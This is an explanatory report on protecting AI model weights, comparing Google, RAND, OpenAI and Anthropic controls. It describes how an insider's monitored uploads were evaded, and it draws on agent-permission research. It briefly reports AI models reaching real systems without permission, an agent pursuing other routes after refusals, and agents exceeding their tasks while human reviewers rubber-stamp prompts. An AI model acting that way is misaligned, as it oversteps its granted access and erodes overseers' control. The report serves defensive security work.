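Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software platform for its AI data centers. His job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the data centers, so he did not have to get past any gateway. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

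Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, from February 2025, raised the number to more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer, and a specialised network card. Google uses this technology to train and run its models, but the charges did not concern model weights.

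Google already had most of the controls a security consultant would recommend. Besides its device checks and two-factor login, it restricted these documents to people who needed them for their work, logged file transfers to outside storage services, and used both software and human analysts to look for suspicious behaviour. Ding met every condition for access because he was an employee using a Google laptop to read documents he was allowed to read.

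Prosecutors say he avoided immediate detection by copying the documents' contents into a notes app on his laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. The new PDFs were probably harder for Google's monitoring software to recognise than the original files. Google logged the uploads, but nobody looked at them closely enough to see what he was doing.

Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. He spent almost five months in China from October 2022. According to the indictment, as reported in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024), a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days during a later trip, in December 2023, to make it look as though he was at work.

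On 2 December, Ding uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account, and Google detected the upload. He told an investigator on 8 December that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not discover his earlier uploads at that point. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He sent his resignation on 26 December, so he must have downloaded the files after signing the statement.

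His behaviour outside Google finally exposed him. The Wire China reports that on 29 December the company's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, where he had presented himself to investors as the head of his startup. Google locked his laptop remotely, searched his network history and found the uploads. By then, more than 19 months had passed since the first upload, and he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

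A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that on 1 September Ding received a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. By October he was appealing, and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

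Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That may have helped Ding in court, but it is not reassuring about Google's defenses, because a more careful thief might not have used a second account that attracted attention or pitched a startup in public while still employed.

Google already had records of Ding's earlier uploads. If investigators had searched them all as soon as they detected the upload on 2 December, they would probably have found the rest of the files before he copied them to his own computer. A company should run that search automatically whenever it catches someone moving confidential files. Preventing any one person from copying so much would be better still, but that is difficult with documents that engineers need to read every day.

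### What each control removes, reduces or leaves alone

The ratings for BeyondCorp apply only to services behind the access proxy. They also assume that the device's private key is in a security chip.

| Threat | Security keys | BeyondCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | Remove it, unless a weaker login remains | Reduces it, because the thief also needs a trusted device |
| Intruder connected to the office network | Leave it alone | Removes the access that came with the connection, but not the intruder |
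| Session token copied to another computer | Leave it alone | Reduces it, because the thief lacks the device's private key |
| Malware working from the employee's laptop | Reduce it slightly, because a new login needs a touch | Reduces it through health checks and narrower access |
| Impostor who deceives the help desk | Leave it alone | Reduces it, unless the help desk also registers a laptop |
| Malicious program approved at an outside service | Leave it alone | Leaves it alone |
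| Flaw in the gateway | Leave it alone | Depends on the gateway, so a serious flaw could defeat it |
| Employee who misuses authorised access | Leave it alone | Reduces it slightly, by limiting what each person can open |

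## How do AI companies control access to model weights today?

Like Linwei Ding, someone with permission to copy a company's model weights will pass checks on the login and the laptop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) therefore recommends limits on what authorised staff can do, as well as stronger checks on who they are. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from attacking unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and proposes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

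RAND based the levels on published sources and interviews with about thirty experts, including security staff at leading AI companies. It offers them as a rough guide, not a standard. The levels reflect expert judgement, and RAND did not measure how often companies at each level lose their weights.

### What each level requires

Each level adds to the requirements of the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Login | Employees' devices | People and copies |
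|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Password plus a text message or app code | Updates usually within two weeks | Relevant groups of staff; most copies in guarded data centers |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Security key or other FIDO login | Security updates within 7 days, or no access | The whole relevant development team; copies on servers only |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No permanent access | Critical updates within 2 days, or no access | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access; a few central locations |
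| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Long random passwords and keys | Stripped-down machines, such as Chromebooks | Copies physically separated from other systems |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key | Frequent inspections for tampering | Nobody works alone; copies on an isolated network or in special hardware |

Hardware keys first appear at RAND's level 2: "Multifactor authentication using FIDO authentication/hardware security keys (e.g., yubikeys) is required." Staff must authenticate again for every sensitive interaction, or whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last did. The rule covers direct access to the weights, code that can reach them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. An engineer who makes one such change every two minutes would have to touch the key 30 times an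 hour.

"FIDO authentication" could include a synced passkey, so a company that wants the protection of a physical device has to use more specific wording.

Level 2 also requires staff to work from the internal network, or over a VPN if they are elsewhere. RAND asks for zero trust at the same level, so being on the right network is only an extra condition and does not replace other checks the way it can in perimeter security.

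### Using the weights without copying them

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2, but it does not design controls against them until level 3. From there on, even authorised staff cannot simply read the weights, since anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. RAND suggests three ways for them to work instead:

- **Reviewed functions.** Researchers can send text to the model and get text back, or run training steps, through software that the security team has checked. The check has to be thorough. A function that reads a single weight looks harmless, but someone could run it again and again until they had all of them.
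- **Limited output.** Researchers can run any code they like beside the weights, but only a little data can leave, such as 400 kilobytes an hour from a server.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers can work freely on computers with no outside connection, and guards or other measures stop them from carrying storage devices in or out.

RAND would let up to 100 people have limited-output access and 50 use the isolated network. Only 20 could make copies, and each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

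The limits on each researcher's output work only if total output is also limited. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model. But RAND suggests allowing up to 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could finish in 20 months. If the model stores each weight in 16 bits, removing a less precise 4-bit copy would take only five months. RAND recognizes that such copies work reasonably well and advises a wide safety margin. It also suggests limiting total output to about 1 percent of the model's size a year, which is less than one researcher's annual quota in this example.

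Approval by a second person has a similar weakness, because an attacker may take over two employees' computers. At level 4, RAND therefore calls for a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code guarding the weights takes effect. This would stop an intruder from proposing, approving and applying a change overnight while the real employees are asleep.

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The figures of 100, 50 and 20 are a compromise between these views. RAND also acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings would break the level 3 rules, because it needs full access to the weights. A company with good tools could probably give fewer people access than one whose researchers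 still need the raw files.

RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024, partly because it would require hardware that nobody had yet built.

### Work since 2024

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's method to algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes AI systems better. They list 44 ways to steal it and propose another five security levels. A rate limit is little use here, since an employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation. A company could therefore guard its weights very well and still lose much of what a rival needs to train a similar model. The researchers mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two levels, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work.

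In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wanted US laboratories to have the option of level 5 within three years. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated that most leading laboratories were then between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3, and that some were well below that. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out at level 2. This was a personal estimate, and the laboratories do not publish their levels, but she had worked with the companies.

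### OpenAI

OpenAI tightened security in its research environments in summer 2026, mostly because of what its own models could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the change to a security incident involving the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

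Right after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to determine which could safely resume. It put stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code and cut more of its systems off from the internet. It also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody is using them. OpenAI aims to stop an intruder, human or AI, from using one compromised program to reach the internet or another internal network.

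OpenAI says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to the stricter environments. OpenAI does not quantify the cost or separate the delays caused by access restrictions from those caused by its other safety work.

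The new monitoring system alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, someone would have an hour, enough to move a terabyte over a connection of about 2.2 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data center. Monitoring therefore needs to be combined with limits on outbound traffic.

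OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published earlier in 2026, covers the weights more directly. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists encryption, multi-factor login, multi-party approval and detailed logs among its protections for unreleased weights. Only authorised staff can use the interfaces to the weights, and OpenAI limits how fast data can pass through them. However, OpenAI writes that the granting of such access "may be monitored and logged", which leaves open whether it always does this.

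OpenAI had explained how approvals work two years earlier, in OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). It built a service called AccessManager, which handles a request roughly as follows:

1. A researcher searches for the resource they need, and an AI model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests a role that gives access to it. The point is to steer people away from broad roles that would also open many other things.
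2. AccessManager sends the request to the approvers that the policy for that resource names. Storage that holds model weights needs multi-party approval.
3. The permission expires after a set period unless the researcher renews it.

The AI model only makes suggestions, so a bad one should do little harm as long as the approvers read what they are approving.

OpenAI also blocked traffic from the research environment to any destination not on an approved list. This stops a thief from sending weights to an unapproved server, but it may not stop one who uses an account at an approved service. Ding, for example, uploaded Google's documents to a personal account on Google's own cloud. A company can reduce this risk by approving particular accounts rather than whole services.

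OpenAI's arrangement in 2024 was less like BeyondCorp in other respects. OpenAI used a VPN to connect to its research environments and did not describe any check on the state of a researcher's laptop. It also allowed exceptions if other controls made up for them, but did not say how many there were.

OpenAI's staff use hardware keys. TechRadar's *OpenAI is making ChatGPT accounts much more secure* quotes the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as calling YubiKeys "a standard part of how we protect OpenAI employees", and an article on the FIDO Alliance's website says they also protect OpenAI's infrastructure. But neither the 2024 account nor the 2026 framework requires a hardware key for access to the weights.

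OpenAI has been more explicit about its rules for customers. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that from June, individuals with access to OpenAI's most capable models for cybersecurity must log in with a passkey or security key. They can no longer recover an account by email or text message, and OpenAI's support staff cannot let them back in. Organisations can instead confirm that their own single sign-on resists phishing. These customers can only use the models, whereas an employee with access to the weights might be able to take a copy of a model. OpenAI may well have stricter rules for those employees, but these documents do not describe them.

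### Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Under the new approach, it publishes reports on the risks of its models and a "roadmap" of safety goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives the example of a goal to launch ambitious research projects on "unprecedented levels of security". By April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. This part of the roadmap is still a promise, because starting a research project is much easier than achieving the security it aims for.

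Anthropic also covers weight security in its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 and in about two pages of its February 2026 Risk Report. Its May 2025 report on the "ASL-3" safeguards, the stricter set it introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, describes how employees get access to the weights. Anthropic requires anyone who needs access to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

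Anthropic had announced plans for nearly the same steps in October 2024 and carried them out within about seven months. It had also planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, much like RAND's reviewed functions, but it did not mention those tools among the measures it described in 2025.

Anthropic says its security measures for employees' computers include managed laptops, device health checks, and software that blocks unapproved programs. It also uses "context-aware" access controls, a term that usually means access depends on the device and circumstances of the request, as it does in BeyondCorp. Anthropic presents these as general measures and does not say which ones a laptop must meet before its user can access the weights.

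Anthropic's most unusual control limits how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. OpenAI restricts where data can go with a list of approved destinations, and a limit like Anthropic's could slow down a thief who uses one of them. The two controls would work well together. Anthropic called its limit preliminary in 2025 and hoped eventually to set it low enough that a thief would very probably be caught before finishing. The work had already been useful because the security team had to find out what data was leaving, and why, before it could set any limit.

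Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easy to confuse with RAND's level 3, but RAND's level includes insiders, while ASL-3 leaves out the ones who matter most for weights. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it adopted the standard. Until then, its policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

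The security key and second approval still make theft harder for these people. But Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards would stop them, and it listed better protection against them as future work. It was also still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, a problem Google also faced during its long migration.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" cannot reasonably include staff at cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, so the exclusion for insiders does not cover them. Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. This is sensible, but Anthropic has to rely on those partners to enforce the controls.

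In 2026, a few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to get a login credential for Anthropic models they had no permission to use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped Anthropic off in April and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and controls on copying them apparently played no part in catching the contractors, who only needed to send the models questions.

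Anthropic has also had trouble with its own models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. An outside evaluation environment that was meant to be closed had mistakenly given them internet access. Requiring employees to touch a security key does not restrict a program that is already running, so both companies also need to limit what their models can reach.

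### What the two companies disclose

The table compares the access rules in OpenAI's 2024 account and 2026 framework with those in Anthropic's 2025 report.

| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | Standard for employees, but not a stated condition of weight access | Required for weight access |
| Managed or healthy device | No stated condition | Used in the company, but not a stated condition of weight access |
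| Multi-party approval | Required | Required |
| Expiry of access | Yes, after a set period | Yes, after a limited period |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Approved destinations only | Limited volume, preliminary in 2025 |
| Number of people with access | Not stated | Not stated |

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Both companies have hired specialists to attack their systems, and Anthropic reports that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early design. OpenAI withholds details of how it detects intruders, which is reasonable because they would help a thief. The number of people with access would help a thief much less, and publishing it would let outsiders compare the companies with RAND's limits.

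### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework, which since 2025 has recommended security levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities. These levels are targets and do not specify which login or device an engineer needs to access the weights of Google's Gemini models.

Google's AI researchers very probably use security keys and BeyondCorp like the rest of its staff. But BeyondCorp does not necessarily cover traffic between production servers, so it may not protect the weights. A researcher might pass through BeyondCorp to open the tool that starts a training run, while separate rules control whether that run can read the weights or copy them elsewhere.

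## Which lessons carry over to model weights?

No AI company appears to have published figures on how well its researchers comply with strict controls on model weights, or how much work they lose because of those controls. Any lesson from Google is therefore an inference from how controls worked in office work to how they would work in research. Following one request from start to finish shows what Google's two controls cover and what a company would have to add.

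### A request to read a checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model has started refusing harmless questions. They plan to run 10,000 prompts through a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and record what happens in one layer. The easiest way would be to copy the checkpoint to another machine, but the procedure below avoids that. It combines controls that Google, RAND and AI companies have described, though none has described this exact sequence.

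1. The researcher's laptop presents its device certificate, and the gateway checks that the laptop is in the highest trust tier. Being in the office makes no difference.
2. The researcher enters a PIN and touches a security key. The gateway asks for this even if the browser has an open session, because somebody may have stolen the session.
3. The researcher requests a role that covers this checkpoint and this kind of job, and that expires after eight hours.
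4. A colleague reads the purpose, the job's code and the amount of data it will return, then approves the request with their own security key.
5. A server next to the stored weights runs the job. It loads the checkpoint into memory and returns only the measurements, so the researcher never receives the file.

The laptop check and the security key touch are copied directly from Google, and they keep out outsiders. If a researcher tries to steal the weights, the only obstacles are the researcher's narrow role, the need to involve a colleague and the restricted server.

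The restricted server also changes how the researcher has to work. If the layer produces 10,000 numbers for each prompt, at two bytes each, the full recording is 200 megabytes. That is a tiny fraction of a one-terabyte checkpoint, but exporting it would take about three weeks at 400 kilobytes an hour, one of the output limits RAND suggests. The researcher should instead calculate averages on the server and take away a table of a few kilobytes. This is practical only if the company provides good analysis software there. Otherwise, researchers have a legitimate reason to keep asking for the file.

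### Where the time goes

The delay that these controls cause one person in a day is roughly:

*delay = touches × seconds per touch + approvals × wait per approval*

Suppose the researcher touches the key 20 times a day, at 5 seconds each, and waits 20 minutes for one approval. The touches take 100 seconds in total, and the approval takes 1,200, or twelve times as long. A login with a key and a PIN took about 20 seconds in the German workplace trial described earlier, and even 20 of those would take only a third as long as the approval.

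So most of the friction comes from waiting for other people. A faster key could save this researcher at most 100 seconds a day, while cutting the wait to 5 minutes would save 900. A company could reduce the waiting by keeping a rota of approvers, or by letting one approval cover a day's related jobs. It could also review a common type of job once and let researchers run it without asking again.

The calculation overstates some losses and leaves out others. A researcher can do something else for 20 minutes, but expensive chips may sit idle, a mistake in the code may require a second approval, and the colleague also loses time. A company should therefore record how long people actually wait, including at night and at weekends, when a 20-minute wait can easily become 12 hours.

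Google's results provide little evidence that researchers will put up with approvals. Its staff readily used security keys, but the keys replaced another login method, and neither method made anyone wait for a colleague.

### What carries over

Phishing-resistant login carries over best, because a security key won't work on a fake login page, whatever the real page protects. The rule against granting access based on network location also carries over. Many people run programs on a research cluster, which is a large group of connected servers, and a compromised program should not be able to read checkpoints just because it runs there.

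A company could also restrict access to model weights gradually, as Google did with BeyondCorp. Before blocking anything, it could log which people and programs read each checkpoint, then test the new rules against that log. Google looked at 30 days of traffic, which would be too short here because a large training run can last for months, and the program that prepares a finished model for release may run only once, at the end. The company should therefore also rehearse a complete release under the new rules.

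A lab should restrict access to weights early. Gonçalves's lesson from Google's old network is that "when ambient privilege exists, expect systems and users to become dependent on it." Ambient privilege is access that everyone in a certain place has without asking. If every job on a cluster can read every checkpoint, researchers will write scripts that rely on this, and each script will need a fix or an exception when access is tightened. Google's exceptions lasted for years, so any exception for weights should have an owner and end automatically on a fixed date, or sooner if nobody uses it.

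Explaining why access was denied helps an honest researcher find the right role, but it is riskier when the requester is an AI agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Telling such an agent why one approach was refused could help it find another. It would be safer to send the explanation to the person responsible for the agent and to suspend the job after a few refusals.

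### How research differs from office work

| | Google's office services | Work on model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tools | Websites in a browser | Typed commands, cluster jobs and custom programs |
| Amount of data | Mostly small pages and documents | Up to terabytes at a time |
| Who makes the request | Mostly an employee | Often a training job or an AI agent |
| What an attacker wants | Many services of mixed value | One set of files |
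| Effect of one bad exception | Exposes some services | May expose a complete copy |

An AI company's main work depends on the kinds of tools that Google found hardest to move to BeyondCorp. Transferring a one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and more than two hours at 1 gigabit per second, so sending every read through a distant proxy could hold up a whole cluster. It makes more sense to check a job before it starts, cut its server off from other networks while it runs, and check it again at intervals, although this is weaker than BeyondCorp's check on every request. RAND adds that companies usually have to keep their models online for customers, which limits how far they can isolate the weights.

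The value of the target matters even more. Google could move most of its staff to BeyondCorp, leave some exceptions and still be much safer, because an intruder who found an exempt laptop got only part of what Google had. Exceptions are more dangerous for model weights, because a single theft can't be undone and state intelligence services have the resources to keep looking for the one person with an exception.

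Even a good login does not restrain an authorised person such as Linwei Ding, so the risk of theft grows with every person who has access to a full copy of the weights. This is a reason to keep the number of such people small. As an invented example, suppose each of them has a 1 in 500 chance each year of being the route by which the weights are stolen, independently of the others. With 50 people, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5 percent. With 20, it is about 3.9 percent.

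### Machine credentials

A training job that crashes overnight has to reload its last checkpoint when nobody is there to touch a security key. AI agents add many more requests of this kind. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite an analysis that found 144 machine identities in companies for every human one. They also cite figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys. An API key is in effect a password for programs, so anyone who copies it can use it. If several agents share one, nobody can tell from the log which of them read a file.

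Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose to replace such keys with short-lived credentials. The authors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, which sells login software. Applied to a job that reads a checkpoint, their method would work like this:

1. The platform that starts the job checks what software it contains, which server it is on and how that server is configured.
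2. If the checks succeed, the platform issues a credential with an expiry time, tied to a private key that the job holds.
3. The job uses the private key to prove its identity to the system that stores the weights, which then decides whether this job may read this checkpoint.
4. Before the credential expires, the job asks for another, and the platform can repeat the checks.

BeyondCorp does something similar for laptops, giving each one a certificate and a trust tier. Kasselman and colleagues also insist that the language model inside an agent must never have access to the credentials. The ordinary software around the model holds them, so a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can't make the model reveal them. Such an instruction might still get the model to misuse its access. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a machine credential proves that a trusted program is running but doesn't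 guarantee what the program will do next.

Many companies share API keys even though short-lived credentials are much better. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, blames the process for issuing credentials. The person who creates an agent usually has no authority to give it credentials at the services it will use, so in practice nobody issues separate ones and all the agents share one. People who wait weeks for access and borrow a colleague's password are using the same kind of workaround.

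Carleton, who works at Anthropic but does not speak for it here, suggests that an administrator approve the agent platform once. The platform could then vouch for each new agent without another approval, and the service would grant permissions based on the agent's stated properties, such as its team. This would remove the reason to share keys. For model weights, however, a new agent should start with no access. Otherwise, anyone who took over the platform could gain access by creating an agent with the right properties.

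### Delegation from a named person

A machine credential identifies a program but not the person it works for. When an agent uses a researcher's own login, the login identifies the researcher but not the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on agent identity, warns that agents running under a user's local account can impersonate that user and have all of the user's access.

According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a better arrangement must prove to an outside party that the requester is an AI agent, acts for a specific person, and has permission for the specific action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes an access token that names both the person and the agent, so the log can show that the agent read the checkpoint and who authorised it.

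Security keys are still useful when a person delegates work to an agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the person log in at that point with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey. In the checkpoint example, the researcher could touch a key once to let an agent run up to 20 tests on one checkpoint before six o'clock. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, it should pass on only part of its permission, perhaps five of the tests.

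South describes revoking permission as a largely unsolved problem once one agent has passed it to others, because some tokens can be passed on without contacting the system that issued them. A fast agent can do a lot in the minutes before a token expires, so it helps to limit the number of operations. For example, a compromised agent could be limited to 20 tests, however quickly it works.

These standards are unfinished. By September 2026, a working group at the IETF, an internet standards body, had adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. In a NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*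 that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes a working group that wants clear boundaries between actions started by users and actions started by agents.

AI companies don't have to wait for all this. South finds that existing standards work well when agents and tools belong to one organisation and the user is present, and that the main gaps appear when agents cross between organisations or work unattended for long periods. Most access to weights should stay inside one company and its cloud provider. A fixed test on one checkpoint is also predictable, so the company can write a narrow permission for it. An agent told to "find out why the model refuses" is much harder to confine in advance, and researchers will probably want this kind most.

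### Human approval for the riskiest actions

A person asked to approve every action an agent takes would soon stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Tests with harmful actions are more informative. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 prompts in which the agent was exceeding its task. The website Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent). They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 89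 percent of the same commands. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since it was making the automated check the default in its own product, but the decline over a session is what one would expect of tired reviewers.

If reviewers of weight requests were equally inattentive, a second approver would not help much. Two people who each independently caught 13.6 percent of bad requests would together catch about 25 percent. Reviewing a colleague's request to use weights is a more serious task than clicking through an agent's commands, so reviewers would probably do better at first, but that may not last if they see forty routine requests a day.

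Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that turns off every permission prompt, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports about agents and users' files involved people who had let the agent do everything without asking. Another 31 involved prompts that did not show the user what would happen. For example, a prompt may show a short, familiar-looking command but not what the script behind it does.

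An approver should therefore see few requests, with the consequences of each made clear. For model weights, a person should have to approve any copy that leaves the secured servers, any increase in the output limit and any change to the code that enforces these rules. Software can check the rest against limits that a person has already approved. Approving a whole plan may work better than approving single steps. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, though many may only want a different approach to the task.

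The approval must also come from outside the agent. Kasselman and colleagues write that the server issuing permissions has to confirm it, and that a click in the agent's own window is not enough. That server can send the request to the approver's phone, so a compromised agent can't fake a colleague's consent.

### Should access to weights be easy?

Some people in the field would think the 20-minute wait far too short. Several of the experts RAND interviewed wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access. Thiergart thinks that stopping the most capable states may require disconnecting the weights from other networks and radically simplifying the systems around them. He asks whether a company could still run its models for customers under those restrictions. A slow process gives defenders time to notice an intruder and discourages people from asking for access that would merely be convenient.

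The possible loss from stolen weights is so large that a lot of friction can be worthwhile. The earlier rule for judging security advice compares its yearly cost with the loss it prevents. Suppose 50 researchers each spend 20 minutes a day waiting for approval, 250 days a year, and an hour of their time costs $200. The company loses about 4,200 hours, or $830,000, a year. If stolen weights would cost it $1 billion, the delay is worth its cost if requiring approval lowers the yearly chance of theft by a tenth of a percentage point. These figures are illustrative, and the result assumes that requiring approval stops some thefts.

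Part of the case against friction is the harm to research, which the hourly figure doesn't count. Thiergart herself says that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that frontier engineers would refuse to move to a data center in the desert. Security can also delay safety research. When OpenAI tightened its research environments in 2026, it moved safety and alignment work to the new ones first, which suggests that it did not want that work to wait.

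The other objection is that friction can make weights less secure. People who find a control tiresome may share credentials, approve requests without reading them or keep a private copy to avoid asking for access again. A private copy of a checkpoint would defeat every control described here. Restricted servers make such copies difficult, but somebody has to administer those servers, and administrators face the same deadlines as other staff.

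Much of this disagreement goes away if a company separates using weights from copying them. Researchers use weights every day, so access should be quick. They could touch a security key, then work in a narrow role through a server that returns only results. Few people need to make a full copy outside the secured servers. If that happens twice a year, requiring a 24-hour wait and a senior executive's approval would delay little work.

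People still disagree about how much research can be done without a copy of the weights. If a company's researchers depend on tools that need the raw files, slowing down copying will also slow ordinary research, and researchers will look for ways around the rule. In that case, the company should improve the tools on its restricted servers before it tightens access further. To find out which tools are missing, it could ask every researcher who requests a copy why they need it, much as Google questioned people who opted out of its new network.
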